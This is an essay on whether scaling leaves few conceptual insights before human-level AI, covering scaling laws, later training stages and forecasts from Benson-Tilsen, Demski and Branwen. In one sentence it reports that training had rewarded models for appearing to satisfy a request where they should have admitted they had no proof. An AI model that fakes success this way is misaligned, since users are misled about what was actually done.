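# How much conceptual insight remains before human-level AI: what the success of scaling shows

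## Scaling, human-level AI and what counts as an insight

Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are neural networks that companies train on very large collections of text and then train further on particular kinds of task. Companies have improved them largely by scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computing power while keeping the method mostly the same. Researchers disagree about what this record implies for human-level AI. Some expect a few more ideas and much more hardware to be enough, while others think most of the necessary ideas are still missing.

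GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but is more than a hundred times larger. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it by putting an instruction and some worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, in its input, without changing its parameters. GPT-3 could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word after a single definition. It scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, while the best earlier system scored 68.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 29.9%, below the 36.6% of a much smaller model that other researchers had trained for the task.

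No component of GPT-3 was designed to learn from examples. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* takes this as support for the claim that simple networks and learning rules suffice for general intelligence, given enough scale and varied data. OpenAI had expected the ability, however. GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of it, and Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test their expectation that it would grow with size. If abilities can arise without anyone designing them, how much is left to discover depends partly on what GPT-3 was doing with its examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

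### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

GPT-3's abilities came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of connections in the network, to make the token that did come next more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0, and if it gave each one a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69.

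Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls with scale along a simple curve. For a training run that makes the best use of its computing power *C*, they fitted

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant. This is a power law: multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Ten times the compute multiplies it by $10^{-0.050}$, or about 0.89, so the loss drops by 11%. Halving it would take about a million times the compute. The fit held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect.

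Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from their curves that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model and little into more data. This was wrong because they had used a single learning-rate schedule for all their runs, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, matched the schedule to the length of each run, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3, the model that started the argument about scaling, had between 1 and 2, according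 to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so by this rule it used its compute rather inefficiently.

The Chinchilla law separates the sources of error:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur because text is not fully predictable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and published corrected constants, with *E* at about 1.82. With those constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and data has a loss of about 1.97. Ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and data, lowers it to about 1.92, which raises the geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%. The total loss falls only slightly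 because most of it is the floor, but the part above the floor shrinks by a third. The correction did not change the main result, that parameters and data should grow equally. A later re-extraction of the same data, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), gave the same result, though with an uncertainty more than forty times wider than Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

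*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these curves as local empirical models whose slopes differ between regimes, and no theorem guarantees that they will continue. The curves also measure loss rather than ability. When Brown and colleagues gave their models LAMBADA as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with examples, the smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20% and GPT-3's rose by 10%. Nobody could have predicted that reversal from the loss curve across the same eight models, which is smooth.

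### The later training stages

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a strong pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with senators, executive orders and stray web text. A model with further training gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

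Much of that difference comes from training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used this approach in simpler settings such as Atari games, and OpenAI later used it for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, it mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to specify, with a smaller gain in capability.

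Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came later and has done more for capability. A program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution of a mathematics problem or by running code against tests, and training reinforces the successful attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a particularly bare version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer *i* received a reward $r_i$ for being correct and in the right format, and the algorithm turned the rewards into an "advantage",

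$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which made answers above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The company showed the model no human solutions at this stage, although the pretraining text surely held many. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, went from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model took a vote among several of its own answers. The model's reasoning also grew longer as training went on, and it began to go back and check its steps. Lambert's September 2026 edition calls reinforcement learning a "load-bearing component" of frontier training, where people once spoke of it as the cherry on the cake.

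### Human-level AI

Human-level AI here means a system that can do, and learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work that people can. People also use other definitions, and the number of missing ideas depends on the definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the more common term for roughly the same goal as human-level AI.) It adapts psychological tests designed for people, following a theory that divides human cognition into broad domains, and produces a score from 0% to 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the systems in the 2025 evaluation do not pass because the definition requires parity in every domain. They are very strong on knowledge but weak on some foundations, including long-term memory storage. The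 paper also notes that the definition does not settle whether performance under prompting is enough.

Whether memory still requires a new insight, for example, depends on the standard. Suppose a company gives its model a searchable file of notes. If the standard is finished work, the file may close most of the gap, and building it took only ordinary engineering. But a psychologist measuring the storage of new memories could reasonably say that the model still lacks this ability and that nobody yet knows how to supply it.

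The words "learn to do" add a different requirement, which is that the system can pick up new kinds of work. Trainers might build practice material for every existing office job and produce a system that does them all, but it would still need another training run when a new kind of job appeared. People need much less practice. The AI news outlet Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driving system has covered. Someone who leaves learning out of the definition can treat that difference as a matter of cost, but for someone who includes it, how to learn from so little practice is at least one candidate for a missing idea.

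### What counts as an insight

An insight is a new idea, one that more resources alone would not have produced, about how to build or train a learning system. People use the word for at least four different things, which causes some of the disagreement over how many insights AI still needs.

The most demanding kind of insight is an explicit theory of intelligence, an account of what thinking consists of that is definite enough to design a system from. Builders of expert systems in the 1970s worked from the theory that expertise is a body of rules. They asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of if-then statements, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Yann LeCun's current programme also starts from a theory, that a mind needs a model of how the world works. He wants networks that predict abstract summaries of what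 happens next instead of words or pixels.

An algorithmic idea found by trial is more modest. Someone tries a hunch about a network or a learning rule and keeps it because it works, and an explanation may come later or never. An engineering refinement, which makes a known method more efficient or more stable, is more modest still. For example, the formula for the advantage above comes from an algorithm designed to simplify an older one and use fewer resources. A new source of training data, such as web text or human comparisons of answers, can improve a model as much as a new algorithm can. Deciding to use such a source is an idea, while collecting more of the same data afterwards is scaling.

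Chinchilla is hard to classify. Hoffmann and colleagues cut model size fourfold for the same training compute, without a new kind of network or learning rule. Their result meets the definition of an insight, because a laboratory with more money and the old rule for choosing model size would have trained more oversized models, but few people would call it a discovery about intelligence.

The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most language models since, is a clearer case. Google researchers introduced it in 2017. It relies on attention, an operation that lets the network draw, at each position in a text, on whichever other positions are relevant. Translation systems already used attention to assist networks that read one word at a time. The 2017 team kept the attention and dropped the word-by-word reading. They wanted better and faster translation and had no theory of intelligence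 to derive the design from, so this was an algorithmic idea found by trial. It also involved a good deal of engineering, because the new network could process all the positions of a training text at once and so keep parallel chips busy. It is harder to judge how much the transformer contributed. The finding that width and depth matter little suggests that the progress did not come from adjusting a transformer's shape. But Kaplan and colleagues took their measurements mainly on transformers, so their curves don't show what the same compute would have achieved with another design.

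Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is hard to classify as an insight. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, describes the method as the existing procedure for learning from human preferences, with a checking function in place of the reward model. It calls the underlying principle common in reinforcement learning and acknowledges earlier work that had done the same for mathematics alone. There was therefore little new in the algorithm, but the method supplied data in the form of a model's own attempts, reliably graded, in any quantity that the compute would allow.

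DeepSeek's formula also shows why such an old principle became productive only recently. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the group's average and the model has nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts gets at least one success in a group of 16 about 15% of the time. At 15.6%, where DeepSeek's model began on AIME, the figure is about 93%. These numbers are only a guide, because they treat the questions as equally hard, which they are not. Pretraining at scale had made the old principle usable by producing a model that succeeded often enough to learn from its attempts. Someone counting insights could record this episode as one new source of data or as no new idea at all, and I see no neutral way to choose.

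### Number, difficulty and understanding

Arguments about AI progress often conflate three separate questions: how many ideas are missing, how hard each one is to find, and whether anyone must understand why they work.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" remain to be cracked at roughly 50%, the outlet Transformer reports. But the number of missing ideas is a poor guide to how long they will take to find. A single idea might turn up in next year's experiments or take decades, while a company that can afford thousands of trials might find thirty small ones quickly. The error in the first scaling rule stood for about two years. Correcting it took a suspicion about learning-rate schedules and some 400 training runs, which is easy by the standards of science, at least for anyone with the hardware.

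The record so far suggests that researchers can make progress without understanding why their methods work. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of data and parameters in three ways. Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues showed that one of the three was faulty and implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used 20, in line with the other two methods, and it worked. Its developers had a slightly wrong description of their own scaling law and didn't need to explain why loss should follow a power law. This doesn't settle whether the remaining ideas can also be found without theory. Trial and error works well when an experiment returns a quick and unambiguous score, and next-token loss is close to ideal for this. Learning from open-ended experience may not offer such a score, and there a theory might be more useful.

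### Systems in 2026

Transformer's 2026 survey describes language models that carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight, and it credits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and operating computers. It also says the models are often unreliable over long tasks with many steps and struggle in open-ended situations where no answer is clearly right. One start-up had presented a design for a 3D-printed sheet as proof of what its own system could do. The sheet was strong, flexible and light, with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. When the survey's reporter and her editor tried the task with Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, it produced printable files for something similar. The files looked passable to them, though they admitted that they weren't qualified to judge. Scientists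 had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, and some of those papers were very probably in the model's training data.

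## The view that understanding intelligence is the bottleneck

According to the bottleneck view, missing ideas about intelligence limit progress toward human-level AI more than shortages of chips or data do. In the strong version, nobody can build a human-level system without first having an explicit theory of intelligence. In the weaker version, several algorithmic ideas are missing, and researchers may find them through theory, luck or trial and error. Some of the best-known objections refute only the strong version.

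### Who holds which version

It is hard to find anyone who defends the strong version without qualification. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher concerned with existential risk from AI who posts as TsviBT, comes fairly close in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He describes a "conceptual AGI" view, which holds that people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. His examples include gradient descent (adjusting a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error), probability distributions and universal computation. He thinks progress on such ideas depends largely on "great natural philosophers doing great natural philosophy about intelligence", and that many of the insights have to come in sequence. But he grants that people can make a system that performs some task without understanding much of it, as modern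 machine learning shows. His position is therefore weaker than the claim that a finished theory must come first.

An argument closer to the strong version appears in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue between Benson-Tilsen and fellow researcher Abram Demski. Demski attributes it to Mateusz, who had attended a live debate between the two. Mateusz thought that anyone who expects superintelligence soon should have a systematic understanding of intelligence that deals with all the shortcomings of present systems in advance.

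Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, has expressed something like the weaker version of this view. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he said he had "specific ideas" about how to get AGI that went beyond "Stack More Layers", his dismissive name for making networks bigger. He wouldn't say what they were, arguing that a true theory of how to build AGI would be dangerous to publish and a false one would make his argument unsound. Outsiders therefore can't judge the ideas. He granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the rival view, because Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had more or less predicted it. But it didn't convince him that the same design with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would perform like a person.

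Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI forecasts, applied the weaker version to language models. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he said he was surer than ever that they would not scale to AGI, though he still gave about a 20% chance that they would scale into something transformative or catastrophic. The weaker version doesn't imply a long wait, however. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* separates whether language models are enough for AGI from how long a better approach would take to find. Someone could think they aren't enough and still expect a better approach to be found in three years.

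### Benson-Tilsen's argument and forecast

Benson-Tilsen gave his reasons for expecting a long wait in the 2023 post and compressed them into short lists in the 2025 dialogue. Put together, they run as follows:

1. A strong mind probably needs several algorithmic ideas.
2. Such ideas do not arise by chance. A given piece of silicon doesn't implement them, just as piles of steel "aren't randomly bridges".
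3. Evolution found them through a very rich search, with rich feedback on how well each design worked.
4. People have few of these ideas, and the ones they have are not that impressive.
5. The performance of present systems is weak evidence that the remaining ideas are already in hand.
6. A forecast of when AGI will arrive should therefore be spread over a long period.

He uses "AGI" to mean a system that affects the world the way humanity did, by working out how to work things out and then using the results. In the dialogue, he and Demski mostly discuss AI that could improve itself rapidly and outdo people at nearly everything. Their figures are therefore for something at least as demanding as human-level AI, and the figures for human-level AI could be higher.

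In July 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% in the 45 years or so after that. His median was around 2075, with a long tail. He warned that these numbers were little more than gut feeling. In the 2025 dialogue, he put the chance that the current work of OpenAI and similar companies leads to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, and in the comments he put his overall chance of AGI by then at 0.5% or 1%. In a 2025 reply to a comment on his earlier post, he wrote that anyone with a median of 2029 was overconfident unless they knew something decisive, and so was anyone who gave AGI less than a 0.05% chance by then.

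The post also suggests how one might build such a forecast from parts, starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for *k* events to happen one after another when they arrive at an average rate λ. If *k* is the number of missing ideas, the probability of having all of them by time *t* is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^j}{j!}$$

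Benson-Tilsen gave no values. Suppose, for illustration, that the field finds one such idea every 15 years on average. The chance of finishing within ten years is then 49% if one idea is missing, 14% if two are and 3% if three are. The median waits are about 10, 25 and 40 years. Someone who thinks the three cases equally likely should give a 22% chance of finishing within ten years, and about three quarters of that comes from the case where only one idea is missing. A near-term forecast therefore depends much more on the chance that very few ideas are missing than on the average number missing.

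### Bridges, breeders and blockers

Benson-Tilsen uses the comparison with bridges to answer an argument he says he often hears, that researchers have removed the obstacles that used to block AGI and so it could arrive at any time. He replies that the absence of obstacles does not make a bridge hold weight, and that someone has to know how to make it do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, offered Benson-Tilsen the counterexample of animal breeders, who get the results they select for while understanding almost nothing about what happens inside the animals. Benson-Tilsen accepts this but points out that breeders choose among genomes that evolution has already optimised, and that AI researchers have no comparable stock of mental material to select from. He says he would expect AGI substantially sooner if they were remixing detailed emulations of human brains.

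Benson-Tilsen is also wary of the idea that AGI needs only one more ingredient, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, became very strong by playing against itself. But he thinks the self-play of children, or of evolving species, contains far more structure than a program playing a board game against its own copy. A working example of an idea like self-play may therefore have only a small part of the power people imagine when they name it.

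Human minds produced web text, so it might be the kind of stock he says is missing. Nick Tarleton made a similar point in a 2025 comment on the post, objecting that training data breaks the comparison with building something from scratch. Benson-Tilsen conceded that it does, but doubted that the data directly supplies the ideas a builder needs. He compared the task to working out how a metal-casting machine operates from commodity prices, which may be possible in theory but is a poor way to learn about casting machines.

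Demski agreed that steel does not assemble itself into a bridge, but said that bridges become much more likely when people are trying to build them. He also thought the argument seemed to prove too much, because anyone applying it before the first bridge was built would have concluded that bridges were a long way off. Benson-Tilsen granted that builders make a large difference, but replied that predicting success within a few years would still require knowing what the first bridge requires, and preferably having seen the core elements work.

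Demski is right that we can't derive a date from the premise. It does show that "nothing obvious is in the way" doesn't imply "soon", but it gives no reason to expect forty years rather than ten. Any such reason has to come from the claim that several difficult ideas are needed, and Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that his case for this rests "fundamentally" on prior expectation. He says that living things don't appear in a vat of amino acids just because the vat is big, and that minds are the most structurally rich things there are. Demski also expects several new ideas to be necessary but thinks they will be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen does. When Tarleton commented on the 2023 post that he saw no way to set a strong lower limit on how much learning methods must improve, Benson-Tilsen agreed that no one knows.

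### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory, so an explicit theory of intelligence cannot be strictly necessary. The strong version of the view is defensible only as the claim that people would take far too long to build human-level AI without one.

Max H, a commenter on the 2023 post, also argued that evolution sets an upper limit on how hard general intelligence can be to create, even in a 1,000-cubic-centimetre container that runs on 10 watts. Evolution is a very crude process, hampered by biological constraints that human designers can ignore. If it overcame every obstacle by inefficient brute force, he reasoned, there can't be very many obstacles that are both hard and independent of one another. He took language models as evidence that much faster methods can remove at least some of them, perhaps the easier ones.

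Benson-Tilsen replies that evolution varied designs along many dimensions at once, over a great deal of time, and tested whole organisms. His example is a genetic change that slightly alters the brain's learning rules and produces a better mind only after 20 years of growing up. Evolution can select for such a change as readily as for one that affects half a second of thought. AI researchers put most of their effort into short tasks with clear scores and test ideas in small training runs before risking a large one, so the improvements they notice are the ones that show up quickly.

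His post applies the same reasoning to a proposal associated with Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, two researchers who have written on AI forecasting. They suggest that with enough computing power, people could simply run a very large artificial evolution. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that this would eventually work, but he expects little to happen in early attempts, because the simulated creatures would not get far beyond what the programmers had built in. More accurate physics might help but would need more computing power. Shortcuts that reduce the computing power needed could also remove some of the dimensions along which evolution found its answers. Much of evolution also happened in sequence, so adding machines cannot speed up all of it.

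This answers the proposal to copy evolution better than it answers Max H, who never said that people would have to copy it. His upper limit is real but loose. Benson-Tilsen himself expects people to make AGI about a million times faster than biological evolution did, which would take roughly six centuries if evolution's time is counted from the first nervous systems, or six or seven years if it is counted from the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages. The number of hard obstacles is similarly uncertain, since a step that was hard for blind mutation could be easy for an engineer, and vice versa. Success on Earth is also poor evidence of how often such a search succeeds, because on a planet where evolution never produced intelligence, nobody would be there to ask about it.

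Another objection is that evolution may have had less to discover than Benson-Tilsen supposes. A commenter on the dialogue, posting as Noosphere89, argued that people acquire most of their abilities within a lifetime. In that case evolution only had to find a good learning process, and learning produced most of the abilities. Researchers would then have less to find too, and they can increasingly afford experiments with as much computing power as a brain is thought to use. But a compact learning process might still take several ideas to build. Benson-Tilsen already believes that the relevant parts of the brain are considerably simpler than the whole organ, and he still expects a long search.

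### What present systems show

It is even harder to settle how many of the ideas people already have, because the answer depends on what counts as an idea. Demski counts changes in training method. Since 2022 the companies have made two that he considers major: training on human preferences and, in 2024, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He takes this as a sign that laboratories can change their approach about once every two years when scaling alone stops producing progress.

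Benson-Tilsen does not dispute that capabilities will keep rising. He compares the forecast with someone who sees carriages pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, and concludes that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that much more powerful, but through other technologies. Demski accepts most of this, but says that in the history of machine learning the choice of method has mattered less than carrying it out well. He thinks genetic algorithms do about as well as deep learning when given similar ingenuity and computing power. That comparison is largely a guess, since nobody has spent anything like the cost of a frontier language model on genetic algorithms.

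In 2025, the claim that performance is weak evidence rested on three observations: the models did poorly on truly novel tasks, needed far more data than people, and lacked abilities that a person with the same knowledge would have had. Demski agreed that all three described the models of the time. He had found that a model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any error he could detect, then make basic mistakes when his question departed from the textbook. But he suspected that ordinary work could fix the causes. For example, larger models learn more from the same data, and training had rewarded models for appearing to satisfy a request when they should have admitted that they had no proof.

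Benson-Tilsen answered that people who see an AI master a task don't infer that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought, an omission he called the missing update. Yudkowsky had discounted language models in a similar way in a 2021 conversation with Ngo, who asked him to imagine a later GPT that could hold its own in an argument with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do this without any ability to do science if its points came from things it had read.

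Demski worried that people could discount successes this way forever, with "creativity" always meaning whatever AI hasn't yet done. The worry is fair, because if every success shows only that a task was easier than it looked, no performance could count against the premise. Its defenders need to say beforehand what would change their minds. Benson-Tilsen has done so, rather reluctantly, naming new mathematical concepts, independent science and learning from much less data.

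Newer evidence has weakened the premise but not refuted it. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, reviewed the signs of accelerating progress and found them impressive but less decisive than they first appear (Wiblin, 2026). Models still struggled with complex real-world work, and he considers the gap between their performance on clean tasks and on messy ones one of the largest open questions in AGI forecasting. The attempts to measure this gap are still rather odd. They include simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

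### Tinkering instead of understanding

If the weaker version is right, the necessary ideas could still come from trial and error instead of theory. Vladimir Nesov argued for this in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's post in 2023. He wrote that when the parts for a simple and revealing experiment are available, an expert can find the experiment by intuition, without clearly understanding why it will work. New parts make such finds more likely, and he thought scaling had recently supplied many, since it had produced abilities that nobody had predicted from a particular run. He therefore expected advances "of unspecified character" for at least a few more years.

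Nesov also explained how tinkering can stop producing discoveries. If no new parts appear for a while and people have tried many combinations of the old ones, the remaining discoveries probably need more complicated experiments, which only someone with a better understanding could design. Failures are related to one another, so a series of them should lower the estimated chance that the whole approach will succeed. He suggested two signs to watch for, either a year or two without a significant breakthrough or the point where scaling stops producing new abilities.

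His forecast has held up well so far. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which applies an old principle to pretrained models, is close to what he meant by tinkering with a new part. Benson-Tilsen agreed at the time that the current wave of progress was special, but said this was very far from clear evidence that it would lead to AGI. This one success is compatible with both opinions.

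Mateusz compared the tinkerer to someone playing whack-a-mole, because researchers who fix one shortcoming in language models then find another. Demski replied that the comparison suits AI safety, where the first missed problem might be fatal, better than capabilities research, where people can try again as often as they like. Mateusz clarified in a comment that he suspected the shortcomings had a common cause, and doubted that fixing them one at a time would remove it. He allowed that it might with unlimited time, but Demski was making a prediction about 2030, so even this defence of systematic understanding becomes a claim about speed.

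AI systems might also speed up the tinkering. Benson-Tilsen expects some acceleration but thinks AI is unlikely to more than double the speed of the research that matters to AGI, because its ideas come from long struggle and even a gifted person may have only one or two in a lifetime. In the comments on his post, he illustrates the limit with a computer program that spends half its running time on one operation. Cutting that operation from 50% of the original running time to 1% makes the whole program about twice as fast, but cutting it further, to 0.1%, gains almost nothing because the other operations still take as long as before.

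Demski thinks the slow part of AI research has been implementation. In his example, a professor has a vision for a system that takes 30 years and several generations of graduate students to build. If that work took a few weeks instead, people could try all the neglected ideas in the literature and get faster feedback on new ones. The two positions differ on how much of the work is implementation, which neither of them measured. If it is half, automating it completely doubles the speed of research, and if it is 95%, research goes twenty times faster.

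### How widely to spread the forecast

Ignorance about the missing ideas is a good reason to spread a forecast over a long period. Shulman argues for concentrating it on the present because computing power for machine learning has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history, so researchers are passing quickly through the amounts that might turn out to be enough. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning if every necessary input is growing, but he thinks one is not. The number of people doing original thinking about intelligence has increased only somewhat, and adding people does little to speed up insights that must come one after another.

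Benson-Tilsen's forecasts are less neutral than the word "ignorance" suggests. His 2023 forecast implies a chance of 0.2% to 1% a year for the first 10 to 15 years, and close to 1% a year for the next 45. In 2025 he gave a figure of 0.5% or 1% by the end of 2030, which is 0.1% to 0.2% a year. Someone with no idea how much is missing would have little reason to put the yearly chance five or ten times lower for the next five years than for the decades after them. The low figure depends on believing that important ideas are missing now. Tarleton also noticed that Benson-Tilsen says he holds this belief "not super strongly", yet gives probabilities that look like those of someone who holds it very strongly.

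Demski instead puts much of his probability before 2030, with a sharp fall afterwards, because he doesn't think spending on computing power can keep growing at its recent pace. If the only change by July 2030 were training runs 568 times larger, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance. His overall estimate fell from 50% or 60% to about 30% during the exchange, after he concluded that the early date required either scaling to succeed by itself or one or two more changes in training method to produce AI assistants capable of major innovation. Most of the difference between his 30% and Benson-Tilsen's 1% comes from their disagreement about whether one or two such changes could be enough.

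## The argument that scaling success leaves little to discover

In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen treats the performance of language models as strong evidence about how many ideas are missing, whereas Benson-Tilsen treats it as weak evidence. Researchers had expected some abilities, above all learning a task from a few examples, to require complicated network designs or special algorithms. Branwen points out that these abilities appeared, without anyone designing them, in a plain network that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. The curve relating loss to compute had also kept its shape up to GPT-3's size. This surprised Branwen, who had thought that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. He concludes that getting from there to general intelligence is mostly a matter of resources.

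The strong form of the hypothesis assumes that only one insight is needed, a network design that keeps working as it grows. Branwen argued that once researchers have such a design, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a large enough network to do well on varied data. He contrasted this with what he took to be DeepMind's view at the time, that people would have to invent the parts of a mammalian brain one by one, even if each part could then scale.

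The argument goes from abilities that have already appeared to a conclusion about abilities that have not, so it needs a reason to expect the missing abilities to arrive in the same way. Branwen's reason is based on what a network has to learn to predict text well.

### From memorising to general procedures

Branwen thinks of a large network as containing a vast number of smaller models, each able to account for part of the data. Those that memorise or rely on superficial patterns are the quickest to learn, so they do best early in training. His main example is arithmetic. A network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so if the data contains few sums, memorising them takes less space than learning to add.

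As the data becomes more varied, memorising sums becomes harder relative to learning to add. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries. For numbers below 1,000 it needs a million, and each further digit multiplies its size by a hundred, while the method of adding column by column and carrying stays the same. A sub-model that memorised all the arithmetic on the web would be enormous, so eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums is one that adds. Branwen thinks large networks favour simple solutions because their many overfitted sub-models average out.

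He explains learning from examples in the same way. Web text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning each one separately is less efficient than learning a general way to work out the task from its context.

Branwen acknowledges that researchers still dispute why large networks generalise. Some of his evidence comes from video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a game learned those particular levels and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. This fits his account, although the levels of one game are much more alike than the problems a scientist faces. He also says that when a problem is rare, there may be too few examples for a network to do better than memorise them. His account therefore gives most reason to expect networks to learn general procedures for things that people write about often and in many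 variations.

To show how far prediction might go, Branwen estimates what a model has learned at each level of loss. He measures loss in bits per character, which is the same quantity as the loss defined earlier but with base-2 logarithms and characters instead of tokens.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
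| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as people use when they do the same task |

The later gains are numerically tiny. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that word, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or knowing that ice cream doesn't melt in a freezer, improves the average even less. Branwen infers that gaining the last few tenths of a bit requires most of what people call intelligence, and that a model that predicts as well as a person would have to understand what it reads.

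He had known this argument for years without finding it convincing, because other algorithms also solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. A text predictor might likewise need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it seemed to show that abilities such as reasoning appear at a practical scale.

His estimate of the gain mixes two units. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more compute would lower it to about 1.24. But the 3.3 is in bits, while the other two figures use natural logarithms, as OpenAI's formula does. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had reduced it by a quarter, and the thousandfold increase in compute would reduce it by another 28%. The mistake made his own case look weaker, since the next reduction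 would be about as large as the one that had impressed him. He wrote that he didn't know what abilities that reduction would bring, and that he knew of nobody who did.

### Sutton's lesson

A year before Branwen's essay, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion from 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress then levels off and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes those systems.

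The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

This doesn't imply that researchers have run out of things to discover. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, but both needed ideas, such as having a Go program learn to evaluate positions by playing against itself. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so he wants people to build methods that can find those contents instead of building the contents in. In his 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts this version of the lesson. He thinks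 the structure that people still have to work out concerns learning and feedback in general, not particular subjects such as vision. The history of chess and speech recognition doesn't show whether anyone has found that structure.

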